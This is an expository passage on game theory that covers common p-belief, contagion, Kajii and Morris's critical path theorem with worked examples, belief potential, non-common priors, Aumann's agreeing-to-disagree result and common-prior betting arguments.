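If the thresholds sum to more than 1, we can scale them down until they sum to 1 and use the same construction, since a type whose belief is below the scaled-down threshold is also below the original one. With a hundred players, an event can be as close to certain as we like without ever being common belief at a threshold of only 0.01. Kajii and Morris's critical path theorem shows that this can't happen to a sufficiently likely simple event when the thresholds sum to less than 1.

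In *Robustness to Incomplete Information*, Oyama (2023) uses a mirror image of this construction to make an action spread. The chosen player sees m + 1 and everyone else sees m. A player who sees m + 1 then assigns a probability slightly above their own weight to *all* the others having seen m. If everyone who sees m has already adopted the action, this probability is high enough for a player who will adopt it only when sufficiently confident that all the others have.

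### How doubt spreads

In all these type spaces, most of the types that fail are certain of the event itself. They fail because they might be facing a type that has already failed, and this possibility pushes their belief just below the threshold. Their failure then causes the next type to fail in the same way. Game theorists call this *contagion*.

Contagion can also start in the middle of a chain. *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2020) gives an example in which two players each choose a risky or a safe action. The risky action gives a player a payoff of 1 if the other also chooses it and −2 if the other doesn't, while the safe action gives 0. A player therefore needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will choose the risky action before choosing it too. The players exchange messages that each go missing with probability α, and a player's type is the number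 of messages they have received. Payoffs are the same for every type, except that a player 1 who has received exactly k messages always plays safe.

If α is 0.1 and k is 20, this cautious type has a prior probability of 0.003. But a player 2 who has received 19 messages gives it a probability of 0.47, and one who has received 20 gives it 0.53. Both probabilities are above one third, so both types of player 2 play safe. Player 1 therefore plays safe after 19 or 21 messages, and the same reasoning extends to lower and higher message counts until every type plays safe.

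Contagion spreads less easily towards lower counts, because each type there is more likely than the one that failed before it. A type that assigns a probability of only 0.47 to the other player being cautious would still take the risk if the threshold were ½. This reflects a general limit that Kajii and Morris found. If the priors converge to a fixed distribution as the event becomes certain, contagion can prevent common belief only if the thresholds sum to more than 1.

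In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026), doubt spreads along an endless line of people. Each person receives a signal about whether the state is high or low. Suppose the signals are right 80% of the time and everyone sees all the signals within some distance r. A risky action succeeds only if the state is high and both neighbours take it too. When r is large, everyone is almost certain of the state, and neighbours have seen nearly the same signals.

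Someone far enough away shares none of your signals, so their signals could be bad enough to make them play safe, whatever you have seen. In that case, the person one place closer to you sees all but one of those signals, and must give a probability of at least 0.2 to the last one having the value that makes the first person play safe. If taking the risk requires more than 80% confidence, this person plays safe as well. The same reasoning applies to each person along the line, including you, so nobody takes the risk, however large r is.

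On a two-dimensional grid, your neighbour sees more signals that you don't see as r grows. The average of those signals becomes predictable, so you can be increasingly sure of what your neighbour believes. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that for any threshold below 1, if r is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each person is very likely to take the risky action when the state is high.

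## When does a high prior probability guarantee common belief?

If the players' thresholds sum to less than 1, a simple event with a high enough prior probability is very likely to be common belief, whatever the type space. Kajii and Morris published this result, the critical path theorem, in 1997. Write S for the sum of the thresholds, and recall that C(E) is the set of type profiles at which E is common p-belief. If S is less than 1, then every simple event E in every type space with a common prior satisfies

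P(C(E)) ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − P(E)), where ξ = (1 − smallest pᵢ)/(1 − S).

In words, the probability that common belief fails is at most ξ times the probability that the event fails. For two players and an event with prior probability 0.99, the formula gives the following.

| Threshold of both players | ξ | Guaranteed probability of common belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | 0.745 |
| 0.499 | 250.5 | no information |

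In the last row the bound is negative. The event would need a prior probability above 0.996 before the formula guaranteed anything.

A landowner who earns 3 from a successful ferry and loses 2 on a useless jetty has a threshold of 0.4. If both owners have this threshold and the prior probability that both have the money is 0.99, there is an equilibrium in which both build with probability at least 0.97, no matter what each knows about the other. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.1 also sum to 0.8, but the smaller threshold is lower, so ξ rises to 4.5 and the guaranteed probability falls to 0.955.

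Surprisingly, ξ depends only on the thresholds, even though a type space can have infinitely many types, linked in any way, and common belief requires confidence at infinitely many orders. With thresholds of ½, a little confidence can disappear at each order until none is left, as the email exchange showed, but with thresholds of 0.4 this cannot happen in any type space if the event's prior probability is above two thirds.

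A result by Barton Lipman, discussed in *On the Strategic Impact of an Event under Non-Common Priors* (Oyama and Tercieux, 2007), makes this more surprising. Lipman considered models where players have different priors but agree on which type profiles are possible. He showed that for any profile in such a model, and any finite number of orders, some model with a common prior has a profile where the players' beliefs up to that order are almost the same. So a common prior rules out practically nothing about finitely many orders of belief at a single profile, though it does limit the total prior probability of the profiles where beliefs are strange.

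### Why the obvious argument fails

Let ε = 1 − P(E) be the probability that the event fails. A player's beliefs in E must average to its prior probability, so player i can fail to p-believe E with prior probability at most ε/(1 − pᵢ). Adding up over the players gives

1 − P(B(E)) ≤ ε × [1/(1 − p₁) + 1/(1 − p₂) + …].

For two players with thresholds of 0.4, the sum in brackets is 10/3. If ε is 0.01, the probability that both players believe E is at least 0.967.

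Each further application of the inequality, starting with B(E), multiplies the possible loss by 10/3. The loss can be 0.111 at the second order and 0.370 at the third, and at the fourth the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Lower thresholds don't help much, because each term in the brackets is greater than 1. With two or more players, the factor is therefore always above 2, and its powers grow without limit. Kajii and Morris point out that this argument guarantees belief at any fixed order if P(E) is close enough to 1, but it can't guarantee common belief.

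The argument overstates the loss because it counts the same failures repeatedly. Suppose E fails only because player 2's type is outside E₂. Player 2 knows this, so among the types that might still believe E, only player 1's can doubt E because of it, but the inequality counts the failure against both players. It also counts the failure again at every order, although each profile includes only one type of player 1, and that type can stop believing only once.

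### Replacing all type spaces with nine cells

To find the true maximum loss, we would like to search through every type space and every simple event with P(E) = 1 − ε. Kajii and Morris made this manageable by noticing that only a few probabilities matter. For two players and one order of belief, we can sort each player's types into three classes:

- Class 0 types are outside the player's own part of E.
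- Class 1 types are inside it but don't p-believe E.
- Class 2 types are inside it and do p-believe E.

However complicated the type space is, this divides it into nine cells.

| | Player 2: class 0 | Player 2: class 1 | Player 2: class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: class 0 | E fails | E fails | E fails |
| Player 1: class 1 | E fails | removed | removed |
| Player 1: class 2 | E fails | removed | stays |

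Let π(1,2) be the prior probability that player 1's type is in class 1 and player 2's is in class 2, and define π similarly for the other cells. The cells where E fails have total probability ε. The removed cells belong to E but not to B(E). We want to find the largest total probability they can have.

The players' beliefs limit it. Player 1's class 1 types give E a probability below p₁, and in their row E fails only in the first cell. The other two cells must therefore hold less than a share p₁ of the row, which means that

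π(1,1) + π(1,2) ≤ r₁ π(1,0), where r₁ = p₁/(1 − p₁).

The number r₁ is the threshold expressed as odds. A threshold of 0.4 gives odds of 2/3, and a threshold of ½ gives odds of 1. The matching condition for player 2 is π(1,1) + π(2,1) ≤ r₂ π(0,1).

We now have a *linear programme*, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. We number the players so that p₁ is at least p₂, and hence r₁ is at least r₂. Adding the two conditions shows that the removed probability is at most r₁π(1,0) + r₂π(0,1). This sum is at most r₁ε, because the two cells together hold at most ε. The total probability outside B(E) is therefore at most ε(1 + r₁).

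We can come as close to this as we like by putting all of ε in cell (1,0) and almost r₁ε in cell (1,2). We say "almost" because a type whose belief exactly equals its threshold still believes. With thresholds of 0.4 and ε = 0.01, the maximum loss is 0.0167, half the bound from the obvious argument.

### The second order of belief

For two orders, we need four classes. Class 0 is as before, class 1 types drop out at the first order, class 2 types drop out at the second, and class 3 types remain. A class 2 type believes E but doesn't believe B(E), because it gives too much probability to the other player having dropped out already. The sixteen cells must meet four conditions:

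- π(1,1) + π(1,2) + π(1,3) ≤ r₁ π(1,0)
- π(2,2) + π(2,3) ≤ r₁ [π(2,0) + π(2,1)]
- π(1,1) + π(2,1) + π(3,1) ≤ r₂ π(0,1)
- π(2,2) + π(3,2) ≤ r₂ [π(0,2) + π(1,2)]

The right-hand side of each condition contains the cells where the other player had already dropped out, and the left-hand side contains the newly lost cells.

This can also be solved by hand. Multiply the condition on π(1,0) by 1 + r₂ and the condition on π(0,1) by 1 + r₁, leave the other two alone, and add all four together. The cell (1,2) then appears on the left with weight 1 + r₂ and on the right with weight r₂, so its net weight is 1. The same is true of (2,1), and every other removed cell has a net weight of at least 1. The total removed probability is therefore at most

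r₁(1 + r₂)π(1,0) + r₁π(2,0) + r₂(1 + r₁)π(0,1) + r₂π(0,2).

The largest weight here is r₁ + r₁r₂, and the four cells have total probability at most ε. So the probability outside B²(E) is at most ε(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂).

With thresholds of 0.4 and ε = 0.01, the worst arrangement is approximately as follows, with all the other cells empty.

| Cell | Probability | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.0100 | E fails because of player 2's type |
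| (1,2) | 0.0067 | player 1 can't rule out (1,0) and drops out at the first order |
| (3,2) | 0.0044 | player 2 can't rule out (1,2) and drops out at the second order |
| (3,3) | 0.9789 | both players remain |

The event's failure makes some of player 1's types doubt, which makes some of player 2's types doubt, and so on back and forth. Each cell lost this way has only two thirds of the probability of the one before. The total probability lost is 0.021, compared with the upper bound of 0.111 from the obvious argument.

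### The critical path

With n players and K orders of belief, each player's types fall into K + 2 classes, so three players and ten orders give 12³ = 1,728 cells. Kajii and Morris guessed from the small cases that the worst arrangement uses only a few of these cells, which they called critical. In a critical cell, one player drops out at some order and every other player's type is in the next class, so they would drop out one order later. In the example, the cells (1,0), (1,2) and (3,2) are critical. The *critical path* is the sequence of critical cells.

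It makes sense that such cells do the most damage. If only one player drops out at a profile, all the others can come to doubt as a result, which is one more player than if two drop out together. The sooner the others react, the more orders of belief are left for doubt to spread through.

Suppose that player i alone drops out at profiles with total probability w. At the next order, each other player j can drop out at further profiles with a total probability of up to rⱼw. We can put these rates in a matrix R. For three players it is:

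| Who has just dropped out | Player 1 next | Player 2 next | Player 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | r₂ | r₃ |
| Player 2 | r₁ | 0 | r₃ |
| Player 3 | r₁ | r₂ | 0 |

Multiplying by R gives the loss at the next order, multiplying by R² gives the loss one order later, and so on. If the event first fails because of player i, the total loss by order K, per unit of initial failure, is the sum of row i in the matrix

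I + R + R² + … + Rᴷ,

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the initial failure itself. Let ξ(K) be the largest of these row sums. The result is an inequality for finite orders of belief: for every simple event E,

1 − P(Bᴷ(E)) ≤ ε ξ(K).

The path shows that a loss of about εξ(K) is possible. To prove the inequality, we must also show that no arrangement of the other cells gives a larger loss. Kajii and Morris used *duality*, the fact that every linear programme has a companion problem with the same optimal value. In the companion problem, we choose a multiplier for each condition. Any choice that gives every removed cell a net weight of at least 1 yields an upper bound on the loss. The multipliers 1 + r₂ and 1 + r₁ gave such a bound in the two-order example.

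Each multiplier counts a unit of lost probability together with the further losses it allows at higher orders. A unit lost through player 1 at the first order counts as 1 + r₂, because player 2 can then lose up to r₂ at the second order. In general, player i's multiplier at order k is 1 plus the sum, over the other players j, of rⱼ times player j's multiplier at order k + 1. At the last order, every multiplier is 1.

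Kajii and Morris first found these multipliers for a smaller problem in which only critical cells can have positive probability, then checked that they also satisfy the companion problem for the whole grid. They do because a player's multiplier never increases from one order to the next, since fewer orders remain for the loss to spread through. Every removed cell off the path therefore also has a net weight of at least 1, so putting probability on those cells can't increase the maximum.

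The finite-order inequality holds for all thresholds below 1, even when they sum to more than 1. For two players with thresholds of ½, every rate in R is 1, so ξ(K) = K + 1. With ε = 0.01, the tenth order of belief must hold with probability at least 0.89. In the type space whose states are 0, 1, 2, and so on, it holds with probability 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895, so the bound is nearly exact. With the same ε but thresholds of 0.6, the inequality guarantees a probability of 0.25 at the eighth order but gives no guarantee at the ninth.

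The inequality also gives some guarantee of common belief in small type spaces. If there are only M type profiles, the sequence stops shrinking by order M, so C(E) equals Bᴹ(E). But the guarantee can be very weak. With two players, four type profiles and thresholds of 0.9, ξ(4) is 7,381, so the inequality implies nothing about common belief unless the event's prior probability is above 0.9998.

### Adding up infinitely many orders

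The events B(E), B²(E), B³(E), … shrink towards C(E), so their probabilities converge to the probability of C(E). To finish the proof, we need the limit of ξ(K).

Let Tᵢ be the total loss over all orders, per unit of initial failure, when the event first fails because of player i. If these totals are finite, they must satisfy

Tᵢ = 1 + the sum of rⱼTⱼ over the other players j.

The solution is Tᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − S). With this solution, rⱼTⱼ equals pⱼ/(1 − S). Summing these terms over the players other than i gives (S − pᵢ)/(1 − S), and adding 1 gives (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − S), which is Tᵢ. The total is largest when doubt starts with the player who has the smallest threshold, because the players with higher thresholds are then the first to react. This largest total gives the constant ξ in the theorem.

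We still have to show that the totals are finite when S is less than 1. Multiplying R by the column of numbers 1 − p₁, 1 − p₂, and so on gives a column whose entry i is the sum of rⱼ(1 − pⱼ) over the other players, which simplifies to S − pᵢ. If S is less than 1, this is smaller than the original entry 1 − pᵢ, so each multiplication by R shrinks every entry by at least a fixed proportion, and the losses have a finite sum. If S equals 1, the column stays the same, so each order can remove about as much as the last. If S is greater than 1, the possible losses grow. This is why the result requires the thresholds to sum to less than 1.

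The table compares the two arguments for two players with thresholds of 0.4 and ε = 0.01.

| Order of belief | Maximum loss, obvious argument | Maximum loss, critical path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.370 | 0.024 |
| 4 | no information | 0.026 |
| all orders | no information | 0.030 |

Oyama and Takahashi later proved the result with the same constant as part of a more general theorem. Oyama describes their proof as simpler and more transparent, but the linear programme has the advantage of showing what the worst type space looks like.

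### The bound can't be improved

Kajii and Morris state that their bound is tight in two senses. First, if the thresholds sum to less than 1 and ξε is at most 1, there are type spaces in which P(E) is 1 − ε and the probability of common belief is as close to 1 − ξε as we like. Second, if the thresholds sum to 1 or more, there is no bound, as we saw in the type space where chance picks a step and then a player.

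For thresholds that sum to less than 1, we can build a nearly worst case by turning the critical path into a type space. Oyama and Tercieux use a type space like this for two players. It has a chain of states along which doubt spreads, and another state that both players recognise when it occurs. When both thresholds are 0.4, each step of the chain is slightly less than two thirds as probable as the one before. Each type's belief then falls just short of the threshold, so the types in the chain drop out one after another.

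If ε is 0.01, the chain has a total probability of 0.0294 in their version. The event is common 0.4-belief only at the separate state, which has the remaining probability of 0.9706, just above the guaranteed minimum of 0.97. As the ratio approaches two thirds, the separate state's probability approaches 0.97.

This type space also shows how the theorem fits with Lipman's result. A hundred steps along the chain, the players have about a hundred orders of knowledge that the event has occurred, but the event is still not common 0.4-belief. The chain can be as long as we like, but the probabilities of its steps shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds 0.03.

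### Other events and other type spaces

The theorem covers only simple events. For other events, such as "at least one owner has the money", Kajii and Morris give a weaker bound. Since B(E) is always simple, and common belief in it is the same as common belief in E, we can use the obvious argument once, to get from E to B(E), and then apply the theorem to B(E). The constant becomes

ξ × [1/(1 − p₁) + 1/(1 − p₂) + …].

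For two players with thresholds of 0.4, this is 10 instead of 3, so an event with prior probability 0.99 is common belief with probability at least 0.90.

The thresholds can be much higher if the players' types are independent. Every type of player i then assigns the same probability to the other players believing E, and this probability is at least P(B(E)). If P(B(E)) is no lower than any player's threshold, everyone who believes E also believes that the others do, so B(E) is p-evident. The obvious argument is needed only once, to bound P(B(E)) from below. For example, with two players and thresholds of 0.9, an event with prior probability 0.999 is common 0.9-belief with probability at least 0.98.

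### Thresholds that sum to exactly 1

When the thresholds sum to exactly 1, whether the probability of common belief tends to 1 depends on how the probability of E does. Suppose we fix the type sets, and so what each player can tell apart, and change only the prior. Suppose also that the prior probability of each type profile approaches a limit, and that these limits form a probability distribution under which E has probability 1. Kajii and Morris prove that the probability of common belief then tends to 1, even if S equals 1.

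The proof uses the critical path to limit what can be lost at a single order. If S is at most 1, no application of the belief operator after the first failure of E removes more than

ε × (1 − smallest pᵢ)/(1 − largest pᵢ).

For two players with thresholds of ½, this limit is ε. A type profile in E with a prior probability greater than ε can't drop out at any order, because losing it would exceed the limit. If the priors converge, some finite set of profiles holds nearly all the probability, and each profile in the set keeps at least some fixed positive probability as ε shrinks towards 0. Eventually each of these probabilities exceeds the limit, so none of the profiles can drop out.

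In the type space of numbered states, state n has prior probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, which is never more than ε, so an event can leave out any one state and still have probability at least 1 − ε. As ε shrinks, the probability of each state tends to 0 and the total spreads over more and more states, so the priors don't converge to any probability distribution.

Kajii and Morris assume convergence throughout their later survey, so its version of the theorem requires the thresholds to sum to at most 1 rather than less than 1. Even with convergence, the theorem can fail when the sum exceeds 1, as in their example of the cautious type, where the thresholds sum to 4/3.

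### Belief potential

The theorem grew out of work on how far a small doubt can spread in a given type space. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) studies when a lack of common knowledge leaves players with only one possible equilibrium. The doubt starts with an unlikely event F. It spreads to the types of one player that give F a probability of at least p, then to the types of the other player that give those types a probability of at least p, and so on. The paper measures this spread by the *belief potential* of F, which is the largest p for which the doubt reaches every type profile.

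An action that some type is certain to take can spread in the same way. To follow an equilibrium, players need a certain level of confidence in each other. Shin and colleagues proved that if this level is below the belief potential of the type space, that equilibrium is the only one left.

The belief potential of an event F depends on whether its complement can be common belief. A type that assigns more than p to the types already reached assigns less than 1 − p to the rest. Apart from borderline cases, F therefore spreads everywhere at level p exactly when its complement is never common (1 − p)-belief. In the type space of numbered states with ε = 0.01, each type that drops out assigns probability 1/1.99, or about 0.5025, to the state just removed. This probability is the belief potential of state 0.

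For two players, the critical path theorem shows that no event with probability 0.01 can have a higher belief potential, as long as its complement is simple. If the event has probability ε and both thresholds are 1 − p, with p above ½, then ξ is p/(2p − 1). Common belief in the complement has positive probability whenever ξε is less than 1, that is, when p is greater than 1/(2 − ε). The event's belief potential is therefore at most 1/(2 − ε). Oyama and Tercieux derive the same limit from a formula that also covers players with different priors.

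Shin and colleagues studied two-player symmetric games with finitely many states. They also took the type space as given, so we can use their result only if we know how doubt spreads in that space. Kajii and Morris start from the prior probability of an event and work out what the players must believe about each other. Their result allows any number of players, unequal thresholds and infinitely many types.

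The earlier work had relied on a 1993 finding by Morris that in a finite type space with two players, some event is common ½-belief at some profiles but not at all of them. The critical path theorem gives a similar result for any thresholds that sum to less than 1, provided that some player has more than ξ types. Four types are enough at thresholds of 0.4. At least one of that player's types has a prior probability below 1/ξ. Let E be the event that this type does not occur. Then ξ(1 − P(E)) is less than 1, so E is common belief with positive probability, but not when the type occurs, because that player then knows E is false.

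## How much depends on the players sharing a prior?

The critical path theorem assumes that all players have the same prior. Kajii and Morris give an example in which two players with different priors agree that an event is nearly certain, but it is never common belief, even at very low thresholds.

Suppose there are 200 states, numbered 1 to 200. Player 1 spreads 99% of the prior probability evenly over the odd-numbered states and 1% evenly over the even-numbered ones. Player 2 does the reverse. Player 1 can't tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. Player 2 recognises states 1 and 200 but can't tell 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on.

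Let E be the event that the state is 3 or higher. E is simple because player 1 can always tell whether it has occurred. Both players give states 1 and 2 a combined prior probability of 0.01, so both give E 0.99. But each order of belief excludes one more state.

| Order of belief | Type that drops out | Its belief in what was left before | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 2's {2, 3} | 0.01 | 4 to 200 |
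| 2 | player 1's {3, 4} | 0.01 | 5 to 200 |
| 3 | player 2's {4, 5} | 0.01 | 6 to 200 |

After 198 orders no states are left, so E is never common belief if both thresholds are above 0.01. If the players had a common prior and thresholds of 0.02, the critical path theorem would guarantee common belief with probability 0.9898.

The general version has 2N states, and each player gives a small share η of the probability to the states that the other favours. Both players then give E a prior probability of (N − 1)/N, and E is never common belief at thresholds above η. We can bring the prior probability of E as close to 1 as we want by increasing N, and we can make η as small as we want.

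The doubt spreads because each type that drops out is 99% sure that the state is the lower of the two it considers possible. A common prior could produce all these types' beliefs, but only if it made each state 99 times as likely as the next. Under that prior, E would have a probability of about 1 in 9,800, so it would be no surprise that E is never common belief. The theorem fails because neither player holds that prior, and the priors they do hold make E nearly certain.

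### How different can the priors be?

Oyama and Tercieux measure the distance between priors by the largest ratio, r, between the probabilities that two players give to the same state. When the players share a prior, r is 1. In the example with 200 states, r is 99.

Oyama and Tercieux (2005), in *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors*, use this measure to extend the critical path theorem. Suppose that n players have the same threshold p, and that each gives a simple event a prior probability of at least 1 − ε. If p is below 1/(1 + r(n − 1)), each player gives common belief in the event a prior probability of at least

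1 − ε(1 − p)/(1 − p − r(n − 1)p).

With two players, when some of player 1's types drop out, some of player 2's types may follow. Player 2's beliefs limit the new loss, measured by player 2's prior, to p/(1 − p) times the old one. But player 1's prior may give the same states up to r times as much probability, so each order can multiply the loss by up to rp/(1 − p). The losses have a finite sum if this factor is below 1, that is, if p is below 1/(1 + r).

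The following table is for two players and ε = 0.01.

| Largest ratio r | Thresholds covered | Guarantee at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.5 | 0.9825 |
| 1.5 | below 0.4 | 0.972 |
| 2 | below 0.333 | 0.93 |
| 3 | below 0.25 | none |

When r is 99, the result covers only thresholds below 0.01, which is just where the example with 200 states takes over.

The same measure, r, limits an event's belief potential, the highest level at which doubt can spread from the event to every state. For two players and an event of probability ε, Oyama and Tercieux prove that the belief potential is at most r/(1 + r − ε), and that some type spaces reach this limit. For a rare event, the limit is barely above one half with a common prior and approaches 1 as r grows.

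Whether players share a prior can decide which equilibrium they play. Suppose two players each choose left or right. They earn 8 each if both choose left, 2 each if both choose right, and nothing if they differ. A player does better by choosing right only if they are more than 80% sure that the other will too. Suppose also that a few types, with a combined prior probability of 0.01, always choose right. With a common prior, these types can't make everyone choose right. But if r is 4, there is a type space in which every other type assigns probability 4/4.99, or about 80.2%, to the other player's type being one step closer to the types that always choose right. Types one step away therefore choose right, then types two steps away, and so on until every type does, and both players earn 2 instead of 8.

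A more familiar way to compare two priors is to take the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. This measure also gives a bound on belief potential, but it can't support a version of the critical path theorem. Oyama and Tercieux construct priors that never differ by more than a small fixed amount, say 0.05, on any event. With these priors, an event can be as rare as we like and still determine what players do at states to which each of them gives a probability of at least 0.05. This is possible because conditional beliefs depend on ratios of probabilities. If player 1 gives a state probability 0.05 and player 2 gives it 0.00005, the difference is small but the ratio is 1,000.

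### What survives when priors can differ freely?

An equilibrium of a complete information game is robust if every nearby game with incomplete information has an equilibrium with almost the same average play. Oyama and Tercieux ask which equilibria are robust when the players in the nearby game can have any priors. Their definition of "nearby" is strict: each player must be almost certain, under their own prior, that all the players know the original payoffs to N orders, where N can be as large as we like.

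Even with this strict definition, hardly any equilibria are robust. A game has a robust equilibrium if and only if it is *dominance solvable*, meaning that only one action per player is left after we repeatedly remove actions that are never best responses. (The theorem covers games in which the same actions are left if we also remove those that are only ever tied for best, which is true of almost all games.) If "nearby" requires only that players probably know their own payoffs, as in Kajii and Morris's definition, each player must have a strictly dominant action.

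The only equilibrium of matching pennies is robust under a common prior, but not when priors can differ. In this game, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they don't. In equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds.

To see why, suppose that player 1's prior gives the two matching outcomes probability 0.4 each and the other two 0.1 each, while player 2's prior gives the matching outcomes 0.1 each and the other two 0.4 each. A player 1 who chooses heads then expects player 2 to choose heads with probability 0.8, so heads is the best choice. The same reasoning justifies every other choice. Oyama and Tercieux start with a few rare types who are committed to heads or tails, and build a chain of types through which these expectations spread to everyone. In the only equilibrium of the resulting game, each player expects to win 80%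 of the time. The same construction works for many other pairs of priors, so no single prediction about play is robust.

Some equilibria become robust again when r is limited. Suppose each player's equilibrium action is a best response whenever they assign probability at least p to the others playing their equilibrium actions. Then the equilibrium is robust to all priors within the limit if p is below 1/(1 + r(n − 1)). For example, if r is at most 1.5, two landowners who would each earn 3 from a successful ferry can rely on the equilibrium in which both build, as long as each stands to lose less than 2.

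### Agreeing to disagree

A common prior also limits how far people can disagree about facts. People who share a prior often have different *posteriors* (their beliefs once they know their types) because they have different information. But Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that their posteriors for an event must be equal if those posteriors are common knowledge.

Suppose it is common knowledge that player 1 gives event A probability x₁ and player 2 gives it x₂. Aumann's test for common knowledge starts with the actual profile and keeps adding profiles that someone considers possible. Let F be the resulting collection. If a type of player 1 appears in F, so does every profile that type considers possible. We can therefore divide F into types of player 1, all of which give A probability x₁, and averaging over them gives P(A | F) = x₁. Dividing F into types of player 2 likewise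 gives P(A | F) = x₂. Both averages use the same prior, so x₁ = x₂.

Monderer and Samet proved an approximate version, in which posteriors that are common p-belief differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman's *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) lowered the bound to 1 − p and gave an example where the posteriors differ by exactly that much.

The sharper limit has a short proof. Let C be the event that the posteriors x₁ and x₂ are common p-belief, and let q be P(A | C). Every type of player 1 that p-believes C has the posterior x₁, because C can occur only when player 1 has that posterior. Together these types cover all of C, since C is p-evident, and the average probability they give C is at least p. The event A has probability q within C and could have any probability from 0 to 1 outside it, so x₁ must lie between pq and pq + (1 − p). The same is true of x₂,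 so the two can't be more than 1 − p apart.

Here is a simple case that reaches the limit, with 12 equally likely states.

| | Player 2: type g | Player 2: type h |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: type a | 8 states, A true in 4 | 2 states, A true in both |
| Player 1: type b | 2 states, A false in both | none |

Type a gives A probability 0.6, and type g gives it 0.4. Each is 80% sure of facing the other, so the posteriors are common 0.8-belief at (a, g). These posteriors differ by 0.2, which is 1 − p for p = 0.8.

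*Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) examines how much of probability theory this result needs. It replaces probabilities with *plausibility* values, which need not be numbers and can't always be ranked against each other. The values must have a form of addition, because otherwise a "difference" between two posteriors has no meaning. One version of the theorem also requires a form of multiplication, while another instead requires conditions on which values are comparable. The results cover, for example, *lexicographic* beliefs, in which a person has a main theory and falls back on others if the evidence rules it out. For models of belief that don't meet the conditions, the theorem typically fails or becomes trivial.

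### How often can posteriors differ?

Two people with the same prior can disagree widely if their probabilities are not common knowledge, but they can't do so too often. Suppose that two forecasters with the same prior each give an event probability 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The probability that the event occurs and forecaster 1 is at 0.9 is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that the event occurs and forecaster 2 is at 0.1 is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. So both forecasters are at 0.9 with probability at least 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. Since each is at 0.9 only half the time, they disagree at most 20% of the time.

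The same argument, applied to the event not occurring, shows that both must be at 0.1 at least 40% of the time, so they can disagree at most 20% of the time. If their posteriors were independent, they would disagree half the time, so a common prior rules out independence. Independence is just barely possible for less confident forecasters, who alternate between 0.75 and 0.25.

Arieli, Babichenko, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz proved in 2021 exactly which joint distributions of posteriors about one event can arise when two people share a prior. Suppose A is a set of possible posteriors for person 1 and B is a set for person 2. The probability that the event occurs and person 1's posterior is in A, minus the probability that the event occurs and person 2's posterior is in B, can't exceed the probability that person 1's posterior is in A and person 2's is not in B. A joint distribution can come from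 a common prior exactly when this holds for every choice of A and B, and also with the two people's roles reversed. For more than two people, the condition concerns profitable trade, a connection that Morris also explored in 2020.

### Bets that everyone would accept

If people's beliefs do not come from a common prior, they can find a bet that all of them expect to win. In the type space of the two landowners, a player 2 without money gave probability 2/3 to player 1 having money. If we change this to 1/3 and keep the other beliefs the same, no common prior fits all the beliefs. If a prior gave the profile (a, d) one unit of probability, it would have to give three units to (a, c) to match type a's beliefs, two to (b, d) to match type d's, and therefore two to (b, c) to match type b's. Type c would then have to give type a probability 3/5, but it gives 6/7.

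Now consider the following bet.

| | c: player 2 has the money | d: player 2 lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| a: player 1 has the money | player 1 pays 1 | player 2 pays 5 |
| b: player 1 lacks it | player 2 pays 5 | player 1 pays 4 |

Types a and b of player 1 each expect to gain 0.5. Type c of player 2 expects to gain 1/7, and type d expects to gain 1. With its original beliefs, type d would expect to lose 2 and would refuse.

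If the players share a prior, there is no bet that every type of every player expects to gain from. The payments in a bet always sum to zero, so the players' expected gains under that prior also sum to zero. If every type expected to gain, that sum would be positive.

Conversely, if the players have no common prior, there is a bet that both want. The priors that fit player 1's beliefs form a convex set, and so do those that fit player 2's. A common prior would be a point in both sets, so without one the sets don't overlap. A plane then separates them, and the coefficients in the plane's equation give the bet's payments.

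*Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of bet. In an *agreeable* bet, every type expects to gain, as in the landowners' bet. In an *acceptable* bet, no type expects to lose and at least one expects to gain. A finite type space has a common prior exactly when there is no agreeable bet. Morris showed in the 1990s that such a space has a common prior that gives every type positive probability exactly when there is no acceptable bet.

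In infinite type spaces, the result about agreeable bets fails for ordinary probabilities unless we add assumptions, such as that there are only countably many states. Hellman and Pintér show that the result about acceptable bets does extend to all infinite type spaces, but with a different condition on beliefs in place of the existence of a common prior. They call this condition *strong consistency* and define it by how the players' sets of possible priors lie relative to each other.

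Two of their examples show why a prior isn't enough. Both have a separate endless chain of states 0, 1, 2, … for every number between 0 and 1. Anne recognises state 0 of each chain but can't tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. Ben can't tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on.

In one example, anyone who is unsure between two states considers them equally likely. Suppose that, on one of the chains, Ben pays Anne 1 at even-numbered states and Anne pays Ben 1 at odd-numbered ones. Nobody expects to lose, and Anne is sure to gain at state 0, so the bet is acceptable.

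In the other example, infinitely many of Anne's types on each chain give probability 2/3 to the lower state. To keep Anne willing, the same bet would have to double its stakes at each of these types, so the stakes would grow without limit. The definition of a bet doesn't allow this, and no acceptable bet exists. Yet both examples have the same single common prior, which spreads probability so evenly that any countable set of states has probability zero. So the prior alone doesn't determine whether an acceptable bet exists.

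### Is the assumption reasonable?

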